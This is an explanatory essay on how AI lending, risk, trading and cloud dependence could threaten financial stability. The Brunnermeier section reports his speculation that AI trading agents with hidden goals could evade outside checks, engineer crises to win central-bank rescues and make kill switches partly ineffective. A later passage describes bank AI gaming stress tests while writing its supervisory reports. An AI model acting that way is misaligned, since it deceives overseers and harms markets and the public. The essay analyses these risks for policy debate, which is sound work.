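A model trained on good years may underestimate how much a recession changes the risk of the same kind of borrower. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) gives a small example, in which a model built on loans from before the 2008 crisis put the default risk of people with low FICO scores at 2.4 percent in 2010, while the actual rate was 2.77 percent. The error was hard to see in the raw figures because the group's default rate had fallen from 6.36 percent in 2006. Lenders had become stricter about which low-score borrowers they accepted, and this outweighed the effect of the weaker economy.

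*Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) examines online lending to small businesses at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using daily data from a US platform that connects them with lenders. In March 2020 applications more than doubled at their peak, and the applicants' credit quality improved. Lenders at first kept offering loans on almost unchanged terms. Then many left the platform, and the number of offers fell to less than a tenth of its peak. The paper concludes that the lenders relied on their old models until they realized the models no longer worked. Traditional banks, which also knew their customers personally, kept lending.

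In this case, people withdrew the credit after losing confidence in their models; no program re-scored the borrowers and refused them. Online lenders also tend to depend on investors for the money they lend, so losing that funding could cause a similar collapse.

Khoei studied about 180,000 new-car loans made during the pandemic by the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. Both companies used automated approval more often above certain FICO scores. At Nissan, the share of automated approvals rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers with scores of 719 and 721 are almost alike, so differences in their default rates can show the effect of automation.

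Khoei found no significant difference between automated and human decisions for loans made before the pandemic. For loans made afterwards, automation raised the probability of default by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 points within 24 months and 14.3 points within 36 months. The human underwriters had responded to the crisis by making smaller loans with shorter terms. They could also adjust for credit scores inflated by payment holidays.

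The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Only 2.7 percent of all loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months, so an effect of 14.3 points can apply only to a small group near the score thresholds. The data also show whether software made the decision, but not whether it used machine learning.

More recently, a model that lenders market as AI reacted too quickly. Upstart, a US company, approves and prices loans for many banks, credit unions and investors. In the third quarter of 2025, its model responded to economic signals by approving fewer loans and raising interest rates, according to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9 to 20.6 percent, even though the company saw no material weakening in borrowers' finances. At the earlier rate, Upstart would have arranged about 69,000 more loans that quarter,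 if the new applicants were as creditworthy as the previous ones.

Dave Girouard, Upstart's chief executive, said on the same call that the system was working exactly as designed and might have been overreacting. He argued that overreacting was better than underreacting, because the model later returned to normal. That makes sense for a single company protecting its investors, but if most lenders used the model, a false alarm could weaken the economy before the model corrected its estimates. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. Upstart expected changes to its methods to halve this kind of unwanted monthly variation.

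The episode was small. The total number of loans still rose 15 percent from the previous quarter, and rejected applicants could try other lenders. But it is a real example of one model tightening credit across many institutions at once.

China provides evidence for the last step, from less credit to more defaults. In November 2017 its central bank unexpectedly restricted the funding of online lenders. The lender that Gambacorta and colleagues studied raised its minimum score for a loan. Across the market, lenders stopped renewing loans to risky borrowers, and many one-person businesses defaulted as a result. The studied lender's default rate rose by 3 percentage points by the end of December and took about a year to return to its earlier level. New rules caused this squeeze, but lenders with similar models could hurt borrowers in the same way if they all cut credit at once.

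### Ten lenders with the same blind spot

Having many lenders protects borrowers only if the lenders make different mistakes. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 20 percent of the borrowers who would repay. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same creditworthy borrower is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, all ten refuse the same 20 percent.

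| How the lenders' errors are related | Sound borrowers refused by all ten |
|---|---|
| Independent | About 1 in 10 million |
| Half of each lender's errors shared | About 1 in 10 |
| One shared model | 1 in 5 |

In the middle row, all ten lenders misjudge the same 10 percent of sound borrowers, perhaps because they buy the same faulty data, and each makes separate mistakes about the rest. Even this partial overlap removes most of the protection borrowers get from applying to several lenders. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) illustrates the same problem with loan approvals across several banks, and concludes that applying to more banks then helps far less than people would expect.

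The best real-world evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied job applicants assessed by models from one vendor, pymetrics. People who sent two to 13 applications were considerably more likely to get the same result every time than if the decisions had been independent.

Applicants have more chances when firms use different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated job applications in which each firm had a language model rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. The share of applicants who got no interviews was clearly higher when every firm used the same model than when each picked one at random. When all the firms chose models from one company, the share was only somewhat higher than with random choices. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have had weak résumés, so the share doesn't measure mistakes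 alone.

A shared model can also make decisions worse on average, even without a crisis. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that take turns choosing from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own judgment or a more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm and it ranks a poor candidate second, the firm that chooses second takes that candidate, although its own judgment might have caught the mistake. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

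That proof applies less directly to banks, which can accept thousands of borrowers and don't have to take the next person on a list. Hedden and Raghavan's reply shows why the lockout problem fits lending better. They argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who misses out but not how many people do. They accept that more people miss out if every firm takes only applicants above a fixed score. A bank with a limit on expected loss selects borrowers this way, and in a recession it may lend less instead of finding other borrowers.

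Competition should reduce the problem in calm times, because a lender can profit from good borrowers its rivals overlook. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. But the paper doesn't model a crisis, when lenders may be too worried about losses to look for overlooked borrowers.

### When an AI agent makes the loan decision

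According to Reuters, Adrian also asked at Sintra, "How do supervisors assess those kind of agentic loan decisions?" He called the decisions "a little bit black box" and described the possible lack of explanation as a key challenge for supervisors.

An ordinary scoring model is easier to test than an AI agent, because a supervisor can enter an application, change one fact and compare the results. An agent might request more documents, question the applicant and propose different terms. Two similar applicants could go through different steps, so a supervisor would need a record of those steps as well as the final score. To find out whether several banks' agents would cut credit at the same time, supervisors would also have to test them on the same applications under the same economic conditions.

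Khoei notes that credit analysts cannot fully see the factors behind an automated recommendation and have to assess the applicant independently. That independence can be useful, since an analyst who saw the recommendation might just agree with it.

Automation is also spreading to loans that used to need more paperwork. Upstart automatically approved less than 1 percent of its home loans when it introduced instant property valuations in June 2025, and about 20 percent by October. It had also begun using AI instead of human reviewers to read documents. In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. The Bank expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly".

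### How AI lending could soften a crisis

Better screening could leave lenders with fewer bad loans when a recession begins, and so less need to cut credit. Machine learning may also perform better than older models once conditions change. After China's 2017 shock, all the models that Gambacorta and colleagues tested became less accurate, but the machine-learning score remained more accurate than the traditional ones, and the method itself accounted for more of the difference than before. This is compatible with Khoei's results, because Khoei compared software with people who could change their standards, while the Chinese study compared kinds of software.

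Lenders with better data may also rely less on collateral, the property a borrower pledges against a loan. When property prices fall, collateral loses value and banks lend less, which can push prices down further. In *Data, Collateral, and Implications for the Credit Cycle* (2020), Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues studied more than 2 million Chinese firms that borrowed from both banks and Ant Group, a large technology company. They concluded that data-based lending could weaken this spiral. In the 2019 paper, a 10 percent change in house prices went with a change of about 9 percent in secured bank lending to firms and about 5 percent in bank lending to small firms. For small-business loans from Ant's online bank, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero.

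Lenders' own data can also keep their models different. The online lender LendingClub's borrower grades once had a correlation of about 80 percent with FICO scores. For loans made in 2014 and 2015, the correlation was only about 35 percent, which suggests that LendingClub was using much more information of its own. But this shows only that one lender moved away from FICO. If many lenders buy the same new score, they replace one shared input with another. Upstart, for example, has its own record of 98 million repayment events, but its model uses that record to make decisions for many lenders.

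Lenders also differ in how much they automate. In Khoei's data, Capital One relied almost entirely on automated decisions for car loans, while Fifth Third Bank used only human underwriters. The Bank of England said in 2025 that the use of AI in credit risk management was "still in its infancy" overall, although some lenders used it to screen applicants and set prices. This variety mattered in March 2020, when small businesses that could no longer get offers online could still approach a bank that knew them. These businesses would have fewer alternatives if those banks adopted similar models and let go of the staff who can assess borrowers without a model.

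## AI in risk management and supervision

After a bank makes a loan or buys a bond, its risk department tracks how much the bank could lose and whether it could still meet its payments. Adrian expects AI to let banks do much of this work in real time instead of over days. Faster risk control protects the firm that uses it, but it can also lead many firms to sell at the same time.

### Inside the risk department

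A large bank may lend to a hedge fund, trade derivatives with the fund's affiliate and own bonds of a company the fund controls. Different desks often record these dealings under different names. Monitoring software matches the names, adds up the amounts and alerts staff when the total nears a limit. In 2021 IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, reported that firms were using machine learning to monitor credit, liquidity and market risks, according to Burges Salmon's *Would you like to know more about how AI is being deployed*. Such software covers only the bank's own books, so it would not have shown any of Archegos's lenders how much the others had lent.

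A bank estimates possible losses by revaluing its portfolio under thousands of simulated market days. Older systems replay past days or draw price changes from a bell curve. A generative model learns from past data how shares, bonds and currencies move together and produces new combinations of price changes. A language model can also turn a description of an event, such as the closure of a shipping route, into a list of price changes to test. Risk managers still have to reject impossible scenarios and add risks that past data don't contain.

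A bank's treasury, which manages its cash, forecasts deposit withdrawals, loan payments and margin calls. Danielsson says treasuries are already among the largest users of AI in banks, and argues that in a shock an AI will decide whether to protect the bank and how fast. It can do so only if the bank lets it act on its forecasts, and few UK firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey gave their AI agents that much freedom.

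### Good forecasts and thin reserves

Danielsson uses the term "wrong-way risk" for growing trust in a model that has learned little about crises. In banking, the term means an exposure that grows just as the other party gets weaker.

Suppose a bank's old model is typically off by $200 million when forecasting daily cash needs, and the bank keeps three times that amount, $600 million, in reserve. An AI model halves the error, so the bank cuts the reserve to $300 million. Then a panic unlike anything in the data drains $500 million more than either model predicted. The bank no longer has enough to cover the loss, as it would have with the old reserve, even though the AI model was more accurate on ordinary days. Regulation limits this danger at large banks, which must hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress. Hedge funds generally face no equivalent rule.

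Models can also fail when old relationships between prices break down. For much of the two decades before 2022, US government bonds tended to rise when shares fell, but in 2022 inflation pushed both down. Suppose a portfolio has 60 percent in shares, with annual volatility of 16 percent, and 40 percent in bonds, with annual volatility of 6 percent. If the correlation between them rises from −0.4 to 0.6, the portfolio's volatility rises from about 8.9 percent to about 11.2 percent. That makes it a quarter riskier, even though neither asset has become more volatile. A machine learning model might detect the change sooner than an older model, or it might be fitted too closely to the old relationship.

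Staff who rarely need to challenge a model may also lose the ability to do so. Chris Churchman, who runs Goldman Sachs's trading platform for clients, warned of "cognitive atrophy" if people outsource their reasoning to AI, according to The Full FX's *The Last Look*.

### When a prudent limit forces a sale

Many firms limit risk with a measure called value at risk. A one-day, 99 percent value at risk of $23.3 million means that the firm expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. If returns follow a bell curve, the formula is:

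value at risk = 2.33 × daily volatility × size of position

A fund with $1 billion of shares and a daily volatility of 1 percent has a value at risk of $23.3 million. Suppose its value-at-risk limit is the same amount. If measured volatility doubles to 2 percent, value at risk rises to $46.6 million, and the fund must sell half its shares to get back to the limit. The rule is sensible for the fund, whose lenders and clients want it to take less risk in a dangerous market. But if many funds have the same rule, they all have to sell when volatility rises, and their sales make prices more volatile.

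Calm markets let a fund build up positions that it may later have to sell. If volatility falls to 0.5 percent, the same limit lets the fund hold $2 billion of shares. When volatility returns to its ordinary level of 1 percent, the fund has to sell $1 billion of them, even without a crisis. If a fund uses only half its limit, volatility can double before it has to sell anything.

The size of the sale also depends on how the fund measures volatility. A slow method gives each of the past 250 days equal weight. A faster one, which JPMorgan popularized in the 1990s, gives the latest return a weight of 6 percent:

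new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest return)²

AI makes it easy to repeat such a calculation throughout the day and to include news and option prices. A US trading day has 78 five-minute periods, so a daily volatility of 1 percent corresponds to about 0.11 percent per period. Suppose the market drops by four times that amount in each of four consecutive periods, losing about 1.8 percent in 20 minutes, and stays at that level until the close. The table shows what the same fund would have to do under the same limit.

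| How the fund measures volatility | New estimate of daily volatility | Required sale |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on 250 days | 1.00% | About $5 million |
| Faster formula, updated daily | 1.07% | About $62 million |
| Faster formula, updated every five minutes | 2.07% | About $517 million |

The first two funds have until the next day to make small sales. The third has to sell half its shares within 20 minutes after an ordinary fall begins. If ten funds like the third sold a combined $5.2 billion in the market described earlier, where $800 million of selling moves the price by 1 percent, the price would drop by more than 6 percent. That would raise every fund's volatility estimate again.

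A well-designed program would probably react less sharply than this simple formula, for example by combining the five-minute estimate with a slower one. Good forecasts could also help, because a fund that saw trouble coming could sell gradually over several days. A firm could also set a floor of 1 percent on its volatility estimates, which would stop its positions from growing in calm years, but it would probably earn less than its rivals while the calm lasted.

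### What an explanation leaves out

After a day of sharp market swings, a supervisor will want to know why a trading program sold. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes explainability, which is how well a person can learn why a model produced an output, from interpretability, which is how well a person can follow the model's inner workings. A small decision tree offers both. A large neural network may have billions of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and nobody can turn them into a readable rule.

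A log might show that at 14:31 a certain version of the model received 300 inputs, calculated a score and ordered the sale of 40,000 shares. That is enough to establish who sold, when and on what data, but not why the model calculated that score.

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, in effect adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. Suppose two programs each sold $100 million on a day when prices fell and volatility rose.

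| What happens in the market | Program A sells | Program B sells |
|---|---|---|
| Prices fall | $20 million | $40 million |
| Volatility rises | $40 million | $60 million |
| Both | $100 million | $100 million |

In program A, the price fall adds $20 million of sales if it is counted first and $60 million if it is counted second, an average of $40 million. Volatility accounts for the other $60 million. In program B, the price fall always adds $40 million and volatility always adds $60 million. SHAP therefore gives the same explanation for both programs, but if prices fall without a rise in volatility, B will sell twice as much as A.

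A supervisor preparing for the next disruption needs the individual rows of this table rather than the averages. The firm can fill in some rows by rerunning the program with different inputs, but 300 inputs that can each be present or absent give about 2 × 10^90 combinations, so it can test only a tiny fraction.

Another method, LIME, fits a simple model to the program's behavior around one decision. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, such as a slightly smaller rise in volatility. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can produce very different explanations, and that no accepted test shows whether an explanation is correct. With a language model, even rerunning the decision may not show this, because the model's answers are partly random.

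Suppose 50 funds sell within a minute. They may have reacted to the same news, to one another's sales or to a faulty price feed. Each fund reports that it sold because prices were falling and volatility was rising, which is consistent with all three causes. To find the cause, investigators would have to rerun the funds' trading programs together without the news, then without the other funds' sales, then with corrected prices. They would need the exact version of each model, and some models update automatically. US regulators took almost five months to publish their main report on the May 2010 flash crash, when trading programs were simpler.

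The trigger might also be too small to notice. Researchers found in 2014 that an imperceptible change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a 2024 Bank of England speech, Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices, caused by bad luck or an attack, could likewise switch a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell".

In a 2024 UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. Regulators disagree about how to treat such models. Under guidelines in the United Arab Emirates, an outside model is unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it, while US and Japanese guidelines let firms adapt their checks to the information they can get. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues favor allowing some hard-to-explain models if they perform better and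 have safeguards, such as an output floor, which stops a bank's model from reducing the bank's required capital below a set level.

### Brunnermeier's case for a human market

A month after Adrian's post, Princeton University economist Markus Brunnermeier made a much stronger claim about opacity at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), he argued that AI agents could come to understand people and central banks much better than people understand AI agents. He calls this "asymmetric understanding".

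Economists have long studied asymmetric information, in which one side knows a fact that the other doesn't. The seller of a used car may know that its gearbox is failing when the buyer doesn't. The buyer would understand the problem if told, so an inspection or a warranty can help. Under asymmetric understanding, disclosure is not enough, because an AI agent might reveal its whole decision rule and the other party still could not interpret it with any concepts she has. Brunnermeier adds that nobody could then fully specify the agent's goals or check them from outside, so a harmful goal could go undetected.

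He expects markets to suffer because investors infer information from prices. When a share drops 5 percent without news, a human investor may guess that somebody has bad news about the company, or that a fund needs cash. Both guesses rely on a rough idea of how other traders think. If AI agents with unknown aims did most of the trading, investors would find it harder to tell bad news from manipulation or a quirk in a program. Bargain hunters would then be slower to buy, and prices could swing more.

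Central banks would face a similar disadvantage. In Brunnermeier's account, AI traders could learn how a central bank responds to trouble and engineer a situation that earns them the largest possible rescue. The central bank might not recognize the strategy until it was too late. Brunnermeier compares such a strategy to move 37, which baffled experts when the program AlphaGo played it against a Go champion in 2016.

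His paper calls circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a large fall, and kill switches, which turn a program off, "partly an illusion". His slides link the problem with kill switches to dependence on AI. A kill switch is of limited use if nobody else can do the essential trading that the program handled.

Brunnermeier therefore proposes dividing markets into segments, including one where only people may trade. He concedes, in passages of the paper quoted in Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible*, that this slower venue might see little activity in normal times. If the AI market failed, regulators would let essential trading move to the human venue. He wants that venue to stay open permanently so that people keep their trading skills. He accepts less efficient markets on ordinary days in exchange for a way to stop a chain reaction during a crash.

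A venue with little trading would have few buyers when everyone arrived at once to sell, though. Regulators would also have to stop people from entering orders that an AI had chosen. The crash could also spread, because human traders would see prices falling in the other market.

He also wants blunter rules. Suppose a regulation requires $2 of capital for every $100 of asset A and $8 for every $100 of asset B, but the two are equally risky. A program looking for loopholes would use $10 of capital to buy $500 of A, because the same capital would support only $125 of B. A flat requirement of $5 per $100 would allow $200 of either, so the program would gain nothing by choosing A. But a flat rule also treats safe assets like risky ones, which gives firms less reason to choose the safe ones.

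Central banks have become more open about their plans over the past few decades, partly to avoid surprising markets, but Brunnermeier argues that predictability helps an AI opponent, and he sees a case for more opacity. He also thinks deliberate vagueness about rescues would fail because an AI could infer the pattern behind it, and that only a truly random choice would be safe. His other suggestions include acting directly in credit markets and trying to influence the goals that developers build into AI models. Ann Saphir of Reuters reported that he also discussed holding two press conferences, one for people and one for machines, but expected that to help only partially.

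Brunnermeier calls his policy ideas speculative and focuses on extreme scenarios so that the authorities can prepare. But he writes that AI's benefits, which include cheaper financial advice and better fraud detection and supervision, "likely outweigh the downside risks".

### Replies to Brunnermeier

Raghuram Rajan, a University of Chicago economist and former governor of India's central bank, gave the formal response, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*. He questioned whether the contest would really be people against AI. Central banks and human traders will have AI too, so both sides may be people with AI. He also asked whether people are any easier to explain or align than machines. A bank cannot read its traders' minds, and rogue traders have hidden huge losses from their employers.

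Financial firms already have ways to deal with counterparties they don't understand. Rajan points to capital, collateral and margin, which protect a lender whatever the borrower's reasons for a trade. Limits on size and leverage restrain any market participant who is cleverer than the rest. This argument is strong for a single firm but weaker for the whole market, because lenders that demand more margin in a crash can force the same sales as a value-at-risk limit.

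Rajan suspects that correlated behavior, as with portfolio insurance in 1987, is a greater danger than asymmetric understanding. To see how alike AI models are, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three noticeably different versions. He also cites the varied beliefs of the language models that Anand and colleagues tested. The nursery rhyme is weak evidence because models can differ in style but still agree about shares, as the three models in Zhang's live-market test often did.

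Brunnermeier defines asymmetric understanding, the paper's central idea, as a failure to interpret the AI "even in principle", but later makes the weaker claim that explainability is not all-or-nothing and that current methods "often" fall short. If current methods are the obstacle, better ones could narrow the gap in understanding, and Rajan mentions research on making models easier to interpret. Brunnermeier's scenario depends on that gap persisting or widening as AI improves.

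Susan Collins, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, told Reuters that papers setting out stark alternatives can help start a robust conversation. According to Saphir, she and other central bankers at the meeting were more concerned with AI's nearer-term effects. Rajan, too, thought that policy changes needed more experience and debate.

### AI on the supervisor's side

Supervisors can use AI to search more data than their staff could read. Adrian mentions programs in France, Portugal, Germany and Japan that look for anomalies. Such a program might learn how a client normally trades, then flag a first-ever $500,000 purchase of a company's shares the day before a takeover bid. The language software at the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of Canada could, for example, detect a sudden increase in complaints about frozen accounts before any official had read enough of them to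 notice.

Germany's regulator, BaFin, added AI to its market-abuse alert system in 2024. Its president, Mark Branson, said the results had become more accurate, according to Reuters' *German financial watchdog* (2025). France's markets regulator, the AMF, says it uses AI to strengthen fraud detection (AMF, 2026). The AMF's *Ai and supervision* (2025) describes its 2023 and 2024 experiments on extracting information automatically from regulatory reports.

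In *Finding a needle in a haystack* (2024), Desai, Kosse and Sharples tested a two-stage system on data from Canada's large-value payment system, to which they added payments they had altered. The first stage separates typical payments from unusual ones, and the second ranks the unusual ones by how suspicious they look. The first stage had a detection rate of 93 percent, well above that of common statistical models. The second scored the altered payments as nearly twice as suspicious as the originals. The system could do worse against real attackers, whose payments may not resemble the ones the researchers altered.

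Most of the IOSCO members that answered a survey for its supervisory toolkit did not use AI to support their monitoring, although a few used it to look for outliers. The toolkit, which IOSCO issued on 25 May 2026, offers supervisors voluntary methods for overseeing firms' AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, which looks at emerging economies, finds that the use of supervisory technology has remained uneven since the 2008 crisis.

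Adrian attributes part of the difficulty to a shortage of expertise, particularly in emerging markets. AI can make up for some missing staff, but an authority still needs specialists to choose, test and question it, and may have to bring them in from outside institutions.

Danielsson is more worried about the difference in speed between supervisors and banks' AI. Supervisors still work largely through PDF reports, inspections and conversations, while a bank's AI can search a fixed rulebook for weaknesses. It might find forms of borrowing that the rules don't count as borrowing, or adjust a portfolio to pass a stress test while leaving its real risk unchanged. The same AI may also write the bank's reports to its supervisor.

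If supervisors catch up by using the same few models as the banks, they may miss the same risks. Ten banks and their supervisor could all conclude that a type of bond is safe, and officials might mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. Danielsson names the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a Korean model, as an exception. But a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and he notes that even freely downloadable models are trained on much the same data as the leading ones.

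For AI to support supervisors' judgment without replacing it, as Adrian wants, supervisors need the time and information to disagree with its results. If they inspect only the banks it flags, they will not discover which weak banks it missed. Inspecting a few unflagged banks at random each year would let them check for these.

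## Shared suppliers and cyberattacks

Banks and supervisors that use the same few AI models can also lose access to them at the same time. In his July post, Adrian treats this as the main risk that AI brings to the financial system's infrastructure. It is a form of concentration risk, which arises when many firms depend on the same few suppliers, and it can arise even if no AI program makes a bad decision.

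### How firms end up with the same suppliers

Few banks could build a leading language model themselves, because training one takes huge numbers of chips and scarce specialists. Banks instead rent one from an AI company, often through a cloud company that also stores their data and runs their software. Cloud companies spread their costs over thousands of customers, so they can usually offer cheaper and more reliable computing than a bank's own data center. Sharing a data supplier also helps, because two firms that use the same price feed are less likely to argue about what a bond is worth. Once a bank has built its systems around one supplier, moving to another can take years.

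Some of this dependence is hard to see. Suppose a bank runs its app on one cloud, buys fraud checks from a software firm and keeps a second card processor in reserve. It has contracts with three companies, but if the software firm and the card processor use the same cloud as the bank, an outage there stops all three services. In their June note on AI and cyber risk, Adrian and colleagues write that authorities have only begun to monitor such dependencies and have few standard ways to measure them.

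The available figures are therefore rough. Retail Banker International reported in October 2025 that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had up to 30 percent of the world cloud market across all industries, Microsoft about 20 percent and Google 13 percent. In finance, the Bank of England's 2024 survey found that outside suppliers provided a third of the AI applications UK firms reported, up from 17 percent in 2022. When firms named their suppliers, the top three in each category accounted for 73 percent of mentions for cloud services, 44 percent for models and 33 percent for data. Mentions don't show how much work would stop if a supplier failed, and the market for AI models has changed a great deal since 2024.

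### Twenty banks and one supplier

Suppose 20 banks each face a 1 percent chance of an outage on any given day, a rate far worse than real suppliers' records but easy to calculate with. The expected number of bank outages is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a day, whether or not the banks share a supplier.

If each bank has its own supplier and the outages are independent, the chance that exactly k banks fail is:

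C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20 − k)

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of 20. C(20, 5) is 15,504, which gives a probability of about 1.3 in a million for exactly five banks. Adding the probabilities for six or more brings the total to about 1.4 in a million.

| How the 20 banks are supplied | Average failures a day | Chance that five or more fail together | Chance that all 20 fail together |
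|---|---|---|---|
| A separate supplier for each | 0.2 | About 1.4 in a million | Practically zero |
| Four suppliers with five banks each | 0.2 | About 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One shared supplier | 0.2 | 1% | 1% |

If 20 banks each used a separate supplier, five or more would fail together about once in 2,000 years. If they all shared one supplier, all 20 would fail together three or four times a year. Using four suppliers would almost rule out a total failure, but at least five banks would fail together more often than with a single supplier, because any of the four could cause such a failure.

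An individual bank has little reason to care about the difference, since its own risk is 1 percent in every row. But when one bank fails, its customers can pay with another bank's card, and the other 19 can lend it cash or take over urgent business. If all 20 fail together, no bank is left to help. Adrian and colleagues make a similar point about security, citing earlier research that firms' incentives to reduce cyber risk may be weaker than society needs.

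A second supplier helps only if it can replace the first. If a bank can switch instantly between two independent suppliers, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day, it loses service on 0.01 percent of days, or about once in 27 years. If it needs both suppliers to work, it loses service on about 2 percent of days.

### The London outage of October 2026

Early on 20 October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the power to a data center in Google's London cloud region. According to Google Cloud's incident report (2026), the building normally had two power lines, but one was disconnected for repairs. A misconfigured controller still detected voltage on the disconnected line, so it never signaled the emergency generators to start. The batteries ran out within minutes, and the servers lost power at 7:00.

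Google divides the region into three zones so that customers can move their work if one zone fails. Many customers' systems tried to move at once, which overloaded the two remaining zones, and some of the moves failed for lack of capacity. One database service took up to 95 minutes to begin switching. Power began to return at 7:54, but Google then had to check storage devices that had shut down abruptly. Most customers did not regain full service until 13:08, after 6 hours and 8 minutes.

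A backup that would be ample for one customer can be too small when every customer needs it at once. Suppose three zones each have 100 units of capacity and are 80 percent full. If one fails, its customers need 80 units elsewhere, but the other two zones have only 40 units free between them, enough for half the displaced work.

Revolut, a British digital bank, listed card payments and cash withdrawals among its disrupted services, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*. Lloyds, Halifax and HSBC also reported disruptions, according to ABC News' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026). Customers of Barclays and Bank of Scotland had problems too, according to King (2026) in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*. Revolut said its customers' money and data were safe. None of these reports mentions a bank running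 short of cash or markets falling.

Exactly a year earlier, an AWS failure had disrupted more than 1,000 companies, including Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, according to *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage* (Gerace, 2025). The three brands belong to the same banking group, so the group had trouble both times a cloud company failed. That could happen if it uses the two cloud companies for different services rather than as backups for each other.

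The London outage began with a power fault, and Google didn't attribute any part of it to AI in its report. But AI services run in the same data centers as other cloud services, and the affected products included Vertex AI Workbench, which customers use to build AI models. As banks use AI for more work, a similar outage could also interrupt their fraud checks and loan decisions, unless they keep an older program or enough staff to do the work.

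Outages are easier to notice than some other supplier failures. If a data company sends out a wrong price, its customers' programs may trade on it. A faulty update to a shared AI model may not produce an error message. Firms could also lose a supplier for political reasons, for example if a government barred its AI companies from serving banks in another country.

### When rules make the problem worse

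Press coverage of the July post focused more on trading than on Adrian's point that regulation can itself increase shared dependence. This can happen even without an official list of approved suppliers. Suppose a regulator requires a security assessment that costs $2 million for each supplier. A supplier with 100 bank customers can recover the cost by charging each of them $20,000. One with four customers would have to charge each $500,000 and would probably lose them. Compliance staff may also prefer a supplier that their supervisor already knows, because they will have less to explain if something goes wrong. Even direct oversight of the largest cloud companies, which the UK began in July, could attract more customers to them if banks treat it as an endorsement.

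Well-assessed suppliers may have better security, and a supervisor can examine four large companies much more thoroughly than 400 small ones. Suppose 20 banks each use a different supplier, and each supplier fails on 1 percent of days. If all 20 banks move to one well-assessed supplier that fails on 0.1 percent of days, the average number of bank outages falls from 0.2 to 0.02 a day. But all 20 banks now have an outage at the same time about once every three years.

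Whether that is an improvement depends on how quickly the damage grows as more banks fail. If 20 failures do 20 times as much damage as one, the shared supplier causes a tenth as much damage on average as separate ones. If damage instead grows with the square of the number of failures, 20 do 400 times as much damage as one. The average daily damage is then 0.001 × 400 = 0.4 with the shared supplier and about 0.24 with separate ones. The shared supplier would have to fail on fewer than about 0.06 percent of days to be safer.

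Adrian says the authorities will have to balance these benefits and risks, but he doesn't say where the balance lies. It probably varies by service. A shared supplier is harder to justify for card payments than for a program that drafts reports. A day without card payments is much worse when every bank is affected, whereas a day without the drafting program does roughly the same harm to each bank, however many others lose it.

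### Less time to repair shared software

The IMF's warnings about AI and cyberattacks began in the spring. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. In internal tests the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that was 27 years old. A week later, during the IMF's spring meetings, Adrian advised governments to be "extremely proactive" about cybersecurity policy, according to PYMNTS's *IMF Warns Governments to Keep Close Watch on AI Threats*, which cited Bloomberg. The IMF made its fullest public statements later, in the June note and in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), a 7 May blog post that some news reports confused with Adrian's July post.

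Adrian and colleagues worry more about the speed and scale of attacks than about new kinds of attack. Banks share operating systems, cloud services and open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. If AI makes it quicker and cheaper to find a flaw in this shared software, attackers can use it against many banks before the banks fix it.

Suppose 20 banks use the same program. Its developer releases a fix for a security flaw, and one bank installs it each day. If attackers need 15 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, five banks are still vulnerable when they succeed. If AI cuts that time to two days, 18 are still vulnerable. The same flaw, repaired at the same speed, then threatens nearly all the banks instead of a few.

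Banks can't install every software fix immediately, because a faulty update can itself cause an outage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, including some at banks. Testing updates first can prevent such outages, but it leaves known flaws unfixed for longer.

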